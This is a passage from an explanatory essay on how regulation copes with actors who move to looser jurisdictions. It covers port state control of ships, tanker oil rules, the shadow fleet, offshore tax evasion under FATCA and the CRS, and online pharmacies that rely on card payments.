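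Inspectors used to work to a flat quota. Under the Paris MoU's *Selection scheme*, they now give each ship a risk profile based on its past inspections and on factors such as its age and type. A high-risk ship becomes due for another inspection five to six months after its last one in the region, a standard-risk ship after 10 to 12 months, and a low-risk ship after 24 to 36 months. According to the shipowners' association BIMCO (2018), a port may inspect the ship during this window and must do so once the window closes. Certain events, such as a collision on the way into port, make an inspection compulsory at any time.

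The inspector goes aboard and checks the certificates, then the ship itself. Anything that breaks an international convention counts as a *deficiency*. The crew may have time to correct a minor one, but the inspector can *detain* an unsafe ship, which means it may not leave until someone fixes the problem. A ship that inspectors keep detaining can lose access to every port in the region.

Paris MoU members carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025, according to the organization's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). They found deficiencies in 9,879 inspections (60%) and detained ships 688 times. The detention rate was 4.18%, up from 4.03% in 2024 and just under 3% in 2019. The Paris MoU couldn't trace the higher rate to any one kind of fault. Fire safety was the largest category of deficiency, with 16.8% of the total. Members banned 19 ships, the most for several years.

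Other regions run similar systems. The Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* records 35,546 inspections, the most in the MOU's history, and a falling detention rate. In the United States, 0.85% of 8,999 safety exams led to detention, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *2025 Port State Control Annual Report Posted* (2026). These rates depend on which ships each region selects and how strict its inspectors are, so a lower rate doesn't by itself mean safer ships.

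### The public ranking of flags

The Paris MoU also ranks flags using three years of inspections and detentions. It compares each flag's detentions with a benchmark of 7% of inspections, allowing a margin for chance. Flags above the margin go on the Black List, flags below it go on the White List, and flags within it go on the Grey List. Panama's ships had 5,731 inspections between 2023 and 2025, so its benchmark was about 401 detentions, and the margin ran from 369 to 433. Panama had 338 detentions, which put it on the White List.

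| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1,163 | 15 | 1.3% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

The three largest open registries are all on the White List, and the Marshall Islands ranks immediately after the United States in the Paris MoU's order. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the shipowners' own trade body found at most one possible weakness on 19 criteria in each of the five largest open registers. Port inspection results are among those criteria, so this is hardly independent confirmation. The White List is also a fairly lenient standard, since Panama qualifies with a rate well above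 the average for all flags.

The ranking gives registries a reason to care about quality. A ship can count as low-risk only if its flag is on the White List and has been audited by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. Low-risk ships may go three years between routine inspections, while high-risk ships must have one every six months. An owner whose ships call at Rotterdam or Antwerp loses money whenever an inspector delays a ship, so a cheap flag with a bad record may turn out expensive. This probably helps explain why the big open registries now do well on inspections, although they have also had decades to build up staff and experience.

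Few ships that call at European ports fly the worst-ranked flags. The ten flags on the Black List together had 2,424 inspections in three years, fewer than half as many as Liberia alone. But the ranking covers only ships that call at the members' ports, so an owner who trades elsewhere has much less reason to care about it.

### Whether inspections make ships safer

The best-known evidence that inspections reduce deficiencies on ships comes from Sweden. In *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008) analysed 4,080 observations from the Swedish maritime authority for 1996 to 2001. Using Poisson models, they found that a ship's age, type and flag were significant predictors of the number of deficiencies. They also found, from 874 repeated inspections, that ships had 63% fewer deficiencies at the next inspection than at the previous one.

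That is a large drop, but inspections may not have caused all of it. A ship with an unusually long list of faults at one visit will tend to have a shorter one at the next even if nobody does anything, because extreme results are often partly luck. A clean comparison group is hard to find, since nobody can count deficiencies on ships that haven't been inspected. An owner who dislikes the result can also send the ship to other waters, so the data will have no second inspection for it. If the worst ships leave, the 63% partly reflects ships moving elsewhere.

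Deficiencies matter mainly because they may lead to accidents. Mejia, Cariou and Wolff (2010), in *Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections*, studied 42,000 inspections in the Indian Ocean region between 2002 and 2009. They credit port state control with a major part in the fall in accidents over the previous decade, but accept that it can't prevent every hazard. But ships, navigation equipment and rules also changed over those years, so it is hard to say how much of the fall inspections caused.

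### Two rules on oil from tankers

Mitchell's study, reprinted in Simmons and Steinberg's *International Law and International Relations* (2007), offers stronger evidence about which rules work. It compares two rules that applied to the same tankers under the same treaties in the same years. Owners widely broke the cheap rule, which the industry had supported, but almost always obeyed the expensive one, which much of the industry had opposed.

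Both rules dealt with oil that tankers dumped on purpose. After a tanker delivers its cargo, an average of about 300 tons of oil clings to the tank walls. Crews used to fill some empty tanks with seawater to keep the ship stable, wash out the others, and then pump the oily water overboard. By the 1970s this put about a million tons of oil into the sea each year. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, estimates that this was twice the amount from tanker accidents.

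The first rule limited what crews could discharge. A 1954 treaty restricted the oil content of discharges within 50 miles of land, and amendments agreed in 1969 were much stricter. Near the coast, discharges could not leave any visible trace. Farther out, a tanker could release no more than 60 litres of oil per mile. Over the whole voyage, it could discharge no more than one fifteen-thousandth of its cargo capacity, which is less than 7 tons for a 100,000-ton tanker. Complying meant cutting the average discharge by almost 98%.

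Tankers could meet the limit without buying anything. In a procedure called *load on top*, the crew collects the oily water in one tank, lets the oil rise, drains off the water beneath and loads the next cargo on top of what remains. Oil companies liked the method because it saved oil, and governments adopted the 1969 limits unanimously.

The second rule, set by treaties agreed in 1973 and 1978, required large tankers to have one or both of two kinds of equipment. *Segregated ballast tanks* hold only seawater, so the water never touches the cargo. *Crude oil washing* cleans the cargo tanks with jets of the cargo itself, and the oil washed off the walls goes ashore with the rest. Tankers built before 1980 needed one of the two systems, those built from 1980 to 1982 needed segregated tanks, and later ones needed both.

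Segregated tanks were a poor investment for an owner. They added about $5 million to the cost of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, while careful use of the older procedures could save $17,000 a voyage. The 1973 conference voted 30 to 7 to require segregated tanks, over the objections of governments that represented shipbuilders and independent tanker owners. One analyst expected almost no one to comply because of the cost.

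The results were the opposite. In surveys from 1972 to 1977, tankers owned by oil companies discharged about three times what the new limit would allow. Tankers owned by independents, who ran two thirds of the fleet, discharged about thirty times the limit. By contrast, 94% of the large tankers built before 1980 and still in service at the end of 1991 had the required equipment, as did 98% of those built later. Tankers of all nations complied, including those whose governments had opposed the rule, so owners could not avoid it by changing flags.

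The figures aren't perfectly comparable. The surveys of discharges ended just before the total limit took legal effect in 1978, and evidence for later years is less direct. Studies for the US National Academy of Sciences assumed that half the fleet was breaking the limit in 1981 and 15% to 20% in 1989. The equipment figures leave out tankers that owners had scrapped, perhaps to avoid the cost of refitting them. But the gap is probably too wide for these problems to explain.

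Mitchell also considers whether owners would have fitted the equipment anyway. Crude oil washing paid for itself, and most owners of older tankers who had a choice chose it. Segregated tanks brought owners no such benefit, so their near-universal use is much better evidence that the treaty worked. American pressure explains why governments agreed to the rule, but the United States built fewer than 5% of new tankers and accounted for less than 20% of world oil imports. If only American law had required the tanks, owners could have fitted them to only enough ships to serve American ports.

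The difference was whose cooperation an owner needed to break the rule. A captain could dump oil at night, far from land, without outside help. But to buy a tanker without segregated tanks, an owner needed a shipyard to build it, an insurer to cover it and a *classification society*, a private body that surveys ships and certifies their condition, to approve it. John Foxwell of Shell told Mitchell that tankers "cannot get insurance without certification, and can't get certification without compliance."

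The equipment rule also required far less monitoring. A tanker making ten voyages a year for thirty years had 300 chances to break the discharge limit, but only one to break the equipment rule, when it was built. Inspectors could still find missing equipment when the ship reached port, whereas an oil slick drifted away and often couldn't be linked to a particular ship.

Enforcing the discharge limits meant winning a court case, often in the flag state. Between 1983 and 1990, port and coastal states dropped 36% of the cases in their own waters for lack of evidence. Fewer than 15% of the cases they referred to flag states ended in a fine, and the average fine never exceeded $7,000. The one simple test was whether a tanker arrived to load with perfectly clean tanks, which meant it had almost certainly dumped its oily water at sea. Only the ports of oil-exporting countries could use this test,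 and they hardly ever did, because ships preferred ports that didn't inspect. Mitchell found no record of a prosecution based on the limit on total discharge.

The equipment rule let a port detain a ship that violated it immediately, without going to court. Detention cost an owner several thousand dollars a day, and a forced refit could cost millions. A few important oil-importing countries were enough to make the threat credible, because owners wanted to sell there. Ports seldom had to detain ships, since shipyards had built the tankers to the standard from the start.

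Mitchell acknowledges that the equipment may have cost more than it was worth. The discharge limits would have protected the sea at lower cost if captains had obeyed them.

### The shadow fleet

The *shadow fleet* is a loose term for tankers, most of them old, that carry oil in breach of sanctions on countries such as Russia and Iran, usually while hiding who owns them. S&P Global counted 940 tankers, with an average age of 20 years, that either had broken sanctions, according to Western authorities, or were at high risk of doing so. That was up from 591 in April 2025, though part of the rise may be due to governments adding more ships to their sanctions lists.

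The gatekeepers in Mitchell's study have much less control over these ships. The owners buy the tankers second-hand, long after the shipyards finished their work. Insurers still matter to the sanctions. Since December 2022, the G7 countries and the EU have allowed their companies to insure and carry seaborne Russian crude only when it sells below a set price. An owner who wants to carry oil sold above that price has to do without those insurers, and may use one that couldn't pay for a large spill or may show a forged certificate.

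Some ships fly a *false flag*, meaning they claim a registry that never accepted them or has since removed them. The state whose flag they claim has no contract with the owner and no registration to cancel. The Paris MoU describes false flags and fraudulent certificates as a growing problem that needs worldwide cooperation. Governments at the IMO are drafting guidelines on registration, partly to deal with fraud, but UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) notes that these will not be mandatory.

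Port inspection fails because tankers can avoid the countries that would enforce it. A tanker can load in a Russian Baltic port, pass Denmark and the Netherlands without stopping, and unload in India or China. The Paris MoU says that such ships may be substandard and escape its inspections because they never call at its members' ports. Indian and Chinese ports can inspect tankers for safety, but their governments have little reason to do so, because they don't regard themselves as bound by Western sanctions and they benefit from the cheaper oil. Oil-exporting countries had similarly little reason to check tanks in the 1980s.

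The remaining option is to intercept ships at sea. Foreign ships have a right to pass peacefully through a country's coastal waters, and on the high seas a warship normally needs the flag state's consent to board a vessel. But a ship with no valid nationality loses that protection, so navies have legal grounds to board a ship flying a false flag.

Boarding a tanker may change little. Estonia stopped the tanker Kiwala in April 2025 because it had no valid flag, found dozens of faults and let it leave about two weeks later, after repairs. In September French forces boarded the same ship off France's Atlantic coast. By then it was called Boracay and claimed the flag of Benin. It sailed on within days. In December 2025 the United States seized the tanker Skipper near Venezuela and kept the ship and its oil. Guyana said the Skipper had been falsely flying the Guyanese flag. Seizure removes a tanker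 from the trade, but each seizure requires armed force and a court's permission, and carries some risk of a confrontation.

Listing a tanker by name, as Western governments do, is much cheaper. A listed ship loses access to insurance and maintenance in many parts of the world, which makes it harder to run and less useful to the owner. But it may keep sailing anyway. Jan Dieleman, head of shipping at the trading company Cargill, warned at a shipping conference that people overlook the side effects of sanctions, which could be devastating. A poorly maintained tanker is more likely to spill oil, and if it has no real insurance, coastal countries are more likely to have to pay for the damage. For tankers that listing pushes out of the regulated market, *r* (relative harm after the move) can therefore be above 1.

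The rules worked for ordinary tanker owners even under a flag of convenience. Enforcement depended on the ship needing a port, insurer or certifier willing to check it and turn it away, and on the owner having no alternative that would accept it.

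## Offshore bank accounts

Moving money to a country with looser rules is even easier than changing a ship's flag. A French resident owes French tax on interest from a bank account anywhere in the world. Holding the account abroad is legal, but hiding the income from the tax authorities is not. For decades people hid such income at little risk by using a *tax haven*, a country or territory that offers foreigners low taxes, secrecy or both.

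### How bank secrecy hid income

When a French bank pays interest to a French customer, it reports the payment to the French tax authorities, so they can tell if the customer leaves it off a tax return. A Swiss bank sent France no such report, and Swiss secrecy law protected the customer's records, so the French authorities had to rely on what the customer chose to declare. *The End of Bank Secrecy* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) estimates that households held about $6 trillion in havens, or 8% of their financial wealth worldwide. Before the reforms of the 2010s, owners failed to declare more than 90% of offshore wealth, according to *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (Parrinello, 2026), a review for the EU Tax Observatory, a Paris research group.

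Many customers also hid their ownership through a *shell company*, which exists only to hold assets for someone else. If a French saver opened a Swiss account through a shell company in Panama, the deposit statistics showed a Panamanian depositor. Johannesen and Zucman found that almost a quarter of all deposits in havens belonged, on paper, to residents of other havens.

### Information on request

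Rich countries first tried treaties under which a tax haven would answer questions about particular taxpayers. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, had promoted these treaties since the late 1990s, but most havens declined to sign until the financial crisis. In April 2009 the G20 group of large economies threatened sanctions against havens with fewer than 12 treaties and declared the era of bank secrecy over. By the end of the year havens had signed more than 300. Almost a third of that year's treaties were with other havens, which helped them reach 12 while conceding little.

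Under such a treaty, France couldn't ask Switzerland for a list of French customers. It had to name the taxpayer and document its suspicion, which was hard while the account was secret. From 2006 to 2010, the United States made only 894 requests under more than 80 treaties. Over the same period, one Swiss bank admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

Customers who felt threatened by a treaty could also move their money to another country. After France and Switzerland amended their treaty in August 2009, one of France's richest people and her wealth manager were recorded discussing her two undeclared Swiss accounts, worth $160 million. The manager suggested moving the money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to exchange information with France. The money returned to France only after newspapers reported on the recording.

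Johannesen and Zucman tested whether other depositors behaved in the same way. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, gave them confidential figures on deposits in 13 havens, broken down by the depositor's country, for each quarter from late 2003 to mid-2011. They compared pairs such as France and Switzerland that had signed a treaty with pairs that had not:

log(deposits) = pair effect + quarter effect + *β* × treaty

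The pair effect absorbs anything that stays constant for a pair, such as distance or a shared language. The quarter effect absorbs events that affect all deposits at once, such as the financial crisis. *Treaty* is 1 if the pair has a treaty in that quarter and 0 otherwise. The estimate of *β* was −0.1156, and since *e*^−0.1156 is about 0.89, a treaty reduced deposits by about 11%. Some of the deposits belonged to companies that had no reason to fear the treaties. If tax evaders owned half of the deposits, as Johannesen and Zucman assume, the evaders' deposits fell by about 22%.

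Depositors appear to have brought little of this money home. Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011, but they shifted towards havens with few treaties. Cyprus signed two treaties that met the OECD's standard and gained 60% in deposits, while Guernsey signed 19 and lost 15%. Each additional treaty that a country signed raised its residents' deposits by an average of 1.2% in each haven that had no treaty with it, but did not raise them in havens that had one.

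The treaties probably caused the fall. Deposits between banks, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, did not respond to the treaties, so a general decline in the havens that signed is unlikely to explain it. The evidence that money shifted between havens is somewhat weaker. When Johannesen and Zucman allowed for separate shocks to each country and each haven in every year, they could still detect the fall but not the shift.

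Swiss figures show little evidence that customers left their money in place and began to declare it, though some may have. In 2011 French residents declared only about 10% of the interest they earned in Switzerland, and declarations grew no faster in countries with a new Swiss treaty than in countries without one.

Most evaders seem to have done nothing, presumably because the treaties hardly raised their risk of detection. The share of harm that the rule blocked (*b* in the formula) was therefore small. For the people who moved their money, *r* was about 1, because a deposit in Hong Kong avoids as much French tax as a deposit in Zurich.

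### FATCA and the tax on American payments

In 2010 the United States passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which requires foreign banks to report their American customers every year without waiting for a request. For individuals, the requirement covers accounts worth more than $50,000, according to NBER's *The Amount and Structure of Taxpayer Wealth in Foreign Accounts*.

A bank that refuses faces a 30% withholding tax on interest, dividends and some other payments from American sources (Boas, Johannesen and colleagues, 2026, *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*). Whoever makes the payment deducts the tax before sending the money, so the United States doesn't have to collect a fine from a foreign bank.

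Suppose a Swiss bank holds American shares and bonds that pay $30 million a year, mostly for customers who aren't American. If the bank refuses to report, the payers hold back $9 million. The loss falls on all of these customers, who can avoid it by moving to a bank that complies. The bank would be giving up honest customers to protect a few American tax evaders.

Moving money to another haven no longer helped tax evaders much, because a bank in Hong Kong with American investments faced the same tax. A bank could avoid the tax only by holding no American investments, and few international banks could give them up because the United States was the world's largest financial centre. These banks also needed accounts at American banks to make dollar payments for their customers, so they had a broader reason to stay on good terms with the American authorities.

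Those authorities had already shown that they would act, having used legal measures from 2008 to obtain customers' names from Swiss banks. *Taxing Hidden Wealth* (Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues, 2020) estimates that American enforcement led about 50,000 people to disclose accounts worth around $100 billion.

Almost all financial institutions agreed to report under FATCA, and the first data arrived in 2015. Governments that had defended bank secrecy now had to let their banks report or see those banks taxed. By 2022, according to Parrinello, 113 countries had FATCA agreements with the United States. Johannesen, Reck and colleagues (2023) found in *The Offshore World According to FATCA* that the reports to the American authorities covered about $4 trillion in foreign accounts, almost half of it in tax havens.

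### The Common Reporting Standard

Other governments wanted the same information about their own residents. In 2014 the OECD published the *Common Reporting Standard* (CRS), under which more than 100 countries and territories now exchange account data automatically. A bank works out where each foreign customer lives for tax purposes. Once a year it sends its own tax authority the customer's name, balance and investment income, and that authority forwards the data to the customer's home country, whether or not anyone suspects wrongdoing.

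The first exchanges took place in 2017, and Switzerland and most other countries joined in 2018. By 2024 the system covered more than 171 million accounts holding nearly €13 trillion, according to the OECD's *Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes* (2025).

The CRS has no equivalent of FATCA's withholding tax. Denmark can't audit a bank in Singapore, and Singapore collects no extra tax by making its banks report Danish customers properly. Boas and colleagues cite an OECD review in which 36% of 101 jurisdictions fell at least partly short of the standard. Parrinello describes research in which the CRS increased the return of money by up to 73% where havens enforced it strongly but had no effect where they enforced it weakly.

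### The effect on tax evasion

The most detailed evidence comes from Denmark. Boas and colleagues matched about 650,000 foreign bank reports a year to the tax records of the whole population, studied transfers between Danish and foreign accounts, and ran an experiment with random audits. They compared the results with an estimate of how much wealth Danes would have kept hidden without automatic exchange.

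Owners brought about 40% of that wealth home and started to declare another 20%. Most of the returned wealth went to the richest 0.1% of households. A further 10% was still undeclared, but the tax authority could now see it and collect the tax through audits. Together these changes reduced the *offshore tax gap*, the unpaid tax on foreign wealth, by about 70%.

This figure is close to a direct measure of the share of harm avoided, because it counts money that Danes moved to a new hiding place as still hidden. It would be nearer 60% if the tax authority never carried out the extra audits. Denmark's tax authority is also well funded, and a poorer country may benefit less from the same reports. *Does automatic information exchange work in developing countries*, from the Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation, describes taxpayers in South Africa with foreign income as notably more compliant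 but still far from fully compliant.

The number of taxpayers in France who declared a foreign account rose from fewer than 150,000 before the reform to nearly 400,000 a year after the first exchange, according to *Global Transparency and Tax Enforcement on Foreign Capital* (Davoine, Le Guern Herry and colleagues, 2026). The paper attributes much of the rise to an offer of reduced penalties, which about 45,000 households took up between 2013 and 2017, disclosing €32 billion. The offer probably worked because people knew the bank reports were coming, although the French authorities had also obtained a leaked list of HSBC's customers in Switzerland and begun winning convictions.

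Studies of deposits find smaller effects. A study summarized by the EU Tax Observatory estimates that automatic exchange reduced deposits in havens by 25% on average and that exchange on request reduced them much less. *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2020) estimates an early reduction of 11.5% from the CRS. These studies don't count people who leave their money abroad and start paying tax on it.

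The total amount of money abroad is an even worse guide to what the reforms achieved. Offshore wealth stayed at around 7% of household financial wealth from 2001 to 2023 (Godar and Vergara 2026, *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency*), so judging by the total alone would make the reforms look like a complete failure.

### Property, crypto-assets and companies

The CRS covers bank accounts, shares, bonds and certain insurance products, but not real estate or crypto-assets. Roughly $45 billion, about 9% of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016, went into British real estate, according to research that Parrinello cites. By January 2026, 76 countries had promised to exchange data on crypto-assets and 26 to exchange data on real estate. The OECD expects countries to start exchanging crypto data in 2027. For now, people can still avoid a report by holding either asset.

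Companies are a larger problem. In data from 16 countries, companies and other legal entities held only 3% of the accounts in CRS reports but 48% of the wealth. A bank has to name a company's owners only if the company is "passive", meaning that its income comes mainly from investments. The customer says which kind of company it is, and the bank is supposed to check. About half of the entities' wealth belonged to "active" ones, whose owners the bank doesn't have to name.

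Leaked records from a bank on the Isle of Man show how much wealth can go unreported. For customers from CRS countries, the rules let the bank leave the reporting of 81% of their wealth to investment funds, trust companies and similar firms, some of which are controlled by the clients they are meant to report. Bomare and Collin (2025), in *When Bankers Become Informants*, found that foreign authorities received reports on only half of the wealth that the bank had to report itself. Loopholes explained another 32%. The bank appears not to have reported the rest, even though the rules covered it.

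This was one bank, and others may do better. But the Danish data point to a similar weakness. When Danes sent money to or from their own accounts abroad, the foreign bank failed to report the account in close to 30% of cases.

### The United States as a destination

The United States receives data under FATCA but has not joined the CRS. Casi and colleagues tested whether staying out of the CRS attracted money. They studied deposits that residents of EU and OECD countries held abroad between late 2014 and September 2017. They compared changes in deposits held in havens, and then in the United States, with changes in deposits held in other countries.

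Deposits in havens fell by about $45 billion and deposits in the United States rose by about $55 billion, according to *Cross-border tax evasion after the common reporting standard* (2021), a summary from the Norwegian School of Economics. In an earlier version of the study, with the same title (2018), deposits in the United States rose by 10.9% relative to other non-havens.

The amounts are similar, but that doesn't show it was the same money. The United States is also only one country, so anything else that drew foreign deposits there in those years could explain part of the rise. The $55 billion is less than 1% of the $6 trillion households kept in havens, although deposits are only part of that wealth. The study is good evidence that some depositors moved, but it doesn't show that most of them did.

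The gap matters most for Latin America, whose residents hold 44% of their offshore wealth in the United States. American authorities send some data to countries with a suitable FATCA agreement, but the data don't identify the people behind company accounts. Automatic exchange nominally covers 76% of Latin Americans' offshore wealth, but Godar and Vergara calculate that coverage falls to 44% if the American data are of little use.

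Other governments can't close this gap by copying FATCA, because a tax on payments from Chile or Denmark would cost an American bank too little to make it report.

### An experiment with anonymous companies

Companies are a useful hiding place, so it matters how easily someone can buy one anonymously. International rules require *corporate service providers*, the firms that set up and sell companies, to identify their customers. Political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether these firms obey.

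Researchers and their assistants posed as 21 fictitious customers, as Sharman explains in the Global Anticorruption Blog's *Global Shell Games* (2014). Some looked harmless, while others resembled money launderers, corrupt officials or people financing terrorism. The paper on the experiment, also titled *Global Shell Games*, describes more than 7,400 emails asking over 3,700 providers in 182 countries for a company that nobody could trace to its owner.

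EGAP's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* reports that in 48% of the replies, providers did not demand proper identification, and in 22% they asked for no identity documents at all. Providers in tax havens followed the rules best, and an untraceable company was three times as hard to get there as in rich countries. Providers in poorer countries also often did better than those in rich ones. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) similarly found that, among 1,639 firms in 176 countries, those in OECD countries were significantly less compliant.

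These percentages are based on replies, not completed sales. A provider that sounded relaxed in its first email might have asked for a passport later, and one that never answered might have been refusing. The buyer would also still need a bank willing to open an account for the company. But these problems affect every group of countries, so they don't easily explain why havens did better than the countries that had pressed them to reform. The reason may be outside pressure, since the G20 had threatened havens with sanctions and nobody could threaten the United States or Britain in the same way.

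These results are old, since they come from a first round of requests in 2011 and 2012. Findley, Haberly and colleagues (2022) describe a second round in 2020 and 2021, which brought the total to more than 12,000.

### The American retreat on company ownership

The United States briefly moved towards the rules it had urged on other countries. According to Haynes Boone's *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Limiting Ownership Reporting Requirements to Foreign Filers* (2026), the Corporate Transparency Act required many companies, from January 2024, to tell the Treasury's financial crimes office, FinCEN, who owned them. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies and American owners.

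In August 2026, the U.S. Treasury made permanent the exemption that frees American companies from reporting their owners, and announced that it would delete the data it already held on Americans (*FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). The Treasury presented this as relief for millions of law-abiding small businesses. Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners, but a foreigner who sets up a new American company doesn't have to report, because the exemption depends on where the company was formed.

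The register was never part of the CRS, so its loss doesn't reduce the information that foreign tax authorities receive automatically. But investigators lose a record that could have helped them find the person behind an American company. The law firm Butler Snow, in *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* (2026), notes that Congress has not repealed the act, so a later administration could try to restore the duty.

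Enforcement against offshore accounts depended on banks valuing access to American markets more than tax evaders' business, and on nearly every other large financial centre also agreeing to report.

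## Online pharmacies outside the law

In most countries a pharmacy needs a licence, and it can sell many medicines only to people with a prescription. Patients who can't get a prescription, or can't afford the local price, can leave this regulated market by ordering from a foreign website. Hiding money offshore required some wealth, but anyone with a credit card could use these sites. The sites depended much more on card payments than on their web addresses.

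Fortune (2025) reports that the US Trade Representative's office put the number of online pharmacies worldwide at about 35,000 and found that 96% of them break the law, many by operating without a licence or selling without a prescription. *Banning Foreign Pharmacies from Sponsored Search* (Chesnes, Dai and Jin, 2014, revised 2018) cites the same percentage for both 2010 and 2016. The 2010 figure came from the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy (NABP), which represents American pharmacy regulators, and the 2016 figure from LegitScript, a company that certifies pharmacy websites.

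Both bodies judged sites by American rules, so a Canadian pharmacy that mails genuine drugs to Americans counts as illegal, as does a seller of fakes. The number of sites is also a poor guide to the number of sellers, because one business may run thousands of sites.

### Who buys and why

The best evidence about customers comes from the leaked records of two Russian drug-selling businesses. Their owners fell out around 2010, and someone on each side leaked the other's records. *PharmaLeaks* (McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2012) uses these records to study more than $185 million of sales by three operations, GlavMed, SpamIt and RX-Promotion. GlavMed and SpamIt, which had the same owners, served just under a million customers between 2007 and April 2010. Three quarters of their orders came from the United States.

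Most customers wanted drugs for erectile dysfunction, which brought in 75% of GlavMed's drug revenue and 82% of SpamIt's. These drugs are fairly easy to get on prescription, so McCoy and colleagues suggest that customers probably bought them online because of embarrassment and price. Ten tablets of brand-name Viagra cost about $194 from a lawful American retailer. GlavMed charged about $43 for the same amount of the active ingredient and RX-Promotion about $23, plus shipping.

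Another group bought drugs that people often abuse, such as opiates and sedatives. These drugs made up 14% of RX-Promotion's orders but 32% of its drug revenue. A third group bought antibiotics, heart drugs and other treatments for ordinary illnesses. These buyers had little to be embarrassed about and presumably wanted to save money on the drug or a doctor's visit.

Customers usually received a product. Repeat orders brought in 27% of GlavMed's revenue and 38% of SpamIt's, which would be unlikely if the sites took payment and shipped nothing. But sales records can't show whether the pills contained the right drug in the right dose.

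### Genuine drugs from foreign pharmacies

Some foreign sites sell genuine drugs. Chesnes and colleagues describe a study in which researchers bought samples of five popular brand-name drugs from three kinds of site and compared them with authentic versions. All the samples from sites certified under American rules were genuine, as were all those from sites certified only by PharmacyChecker, a private company, or by a Canadian trade association. Samples from the second group cost 49% less than those from the American-certified sites. Samples from uncertified sites cost 55% less, but eight of them failed the comparison, all sold as Viagra.

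On those figures, a drug that cost $100 from an American-certified site cost about $51 from a site with one of the other certificates and $45 from an uncertified one. Buyers who chose the uncertified site over the one with another certificate saved about $6 and took a much bigger risk.

Chesnes and colleagues also cite a survey of members of RxRights, a group that campaigns for cheaper medicines. Of the 2,907 who bought prescription drugs, 55% had bought some online in the past year, and nearly three quarters of those online shoppers used only foreign sites. Cost was a reason for 91%, although most had insurance. RxRights members probably care more about cost than other patients do.

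So *r* (relative harm after the move) varies widely in this market. An American who buys genuine heart medicine from a careful Canadian pharmacy breaks the import rules but may come to no harm, and may even be better off if the American price would have led them to skip doses. The US Food and Drug Administration often lets such parcels through if they hold no more than three months' supply for personal use. An addict who buys opiates online without seeing a doctor is in far more danger. A rule that treats both sellers alike may send patients away from the safe one.

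### One order from advertisement to parcel

*Click Trajectories*, a 2011 paper by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, traced how the dangerous part of the trade worked. The researchers collected nearly a billion web links from junk email over three months in 2010, followed them to shops selling drugs, fake luxury goods and pirated software, and then made purchases.

One of their examples began on October 27, 2010, when Grum, a network of hijacked computers, sent an email headed "VIAGRA Official Site". The link led to a web address registered nine days earlier with a Russian company. A computer in China directed the browser to a server in Brazil, which displayed a shop called Pharmacy Express. At the checkout, a server in Turkey took the customer's card details. The money went to Azerigazbank, a bank in Baku, Azerbaijan. Ten days later, a padded envelope of pills arrived from a supplier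 in Chennai, India.

Pharmacy Express belonged to an *affiliate programme*, a business that runs the shop, takes payments and arranges delivery, while independent advertisers bring in customers for a commission. The team traced 54,220 web addresses selling drugs to only 30 programmes or shop brands. Pharmacy Express alone had more than 14,000 addresses.

The team attempted 120 purchases, using prepaid Visa cards from a company that agreed to share its transaction records. To stay within the law, they bought only products that needed no prescription. Of the 120 orders, 76 were authorized and 56 reached final payment, of which 49 arrived. The records showed which bank had received the money each time, and only 13 banks handled the 76 authorized orders. Three of them handled payment for over 95% of the goods advertised in the junk email.

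That last figure covers drugs, fake watches and software together. It weights each programme by how much email advertised it, not by its sales, and leaves out shops that found their customers in other ways. The leaked records show a similar pattern, though. GlavMed and SpamIt tried 21 payment companies over the years, and three handled 84% of their revenue.

### Why a bank was harder to replace than a domain

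A *domain* is the registered name in a web address. In 2010, a domain could cost less than $1 if bought in bulk, and about 900 companies were accredited to register the common kinds. A seller who lost a domain could get another within minutes. Servers were nearly as easy to replace, since there were thousands of hosting companies, and some that ignored complaints charged as little as $30 a month.

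To take card payments, a shop needs a *merchant account* from a bank in the Visa or Mastercard network. If customers dispute their payments and the shop has vanished, the bank has to refund them. Banks therefore investigate new merchants for days or weeks, and many refuse drug sellers. Those that accept them commonly withhold 10% of the shop's revenue for up to 180 days, and a shop that loses its account may never get that money.

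GlavMed and SpamIt took $67.7 million in 2009. If they had used a single bank on those terms, the money at risk at any time would have been about

$67.7 million × ½ year × 10% = $3.4 million

Their operators put profit at 10% to 20% of revenue, or $7 million to $14 million that year, so losing the account could have cost them a quarter to half of a year's profit. They reduced the risk by using several payment companies, but each took time to find.

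The accounts also show how little the drugs themselves mattered to the business.

| GlavMed and SpamIt, 2009 | Per $100 of sales |
|---|---|
| Commission to advertisers | $36.80 |
| Shipping | $11.50 |
| Card processing (estimate) | $10.00 |
| Drugs | $6.20 |
| Refunds | $2.80 |
| Left for overheads and profit | $32.70 |

Online pharmacies operating outside the law spent less than $1 on domains per $100 of sales. A policy that tripled that cost would have left them most of their profit, while losing card payments for a few weeks stopped nearly all their income.

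In May 2010, after a complaint from Visa, an Icelandic bank closed the accounts that RX-Promotion, an online pharmacy programme, used to sell controlled drugs such as opiates. The closure stopped its opiate sales for twelve weeks. RX-Promotion also had to pay large fines and made a loss in at least one month. On August 2, its payment company opened new accounts with banks in Azerbaijan. In September, its best month in the leaked financial records, profit was more than 30% of revenue.

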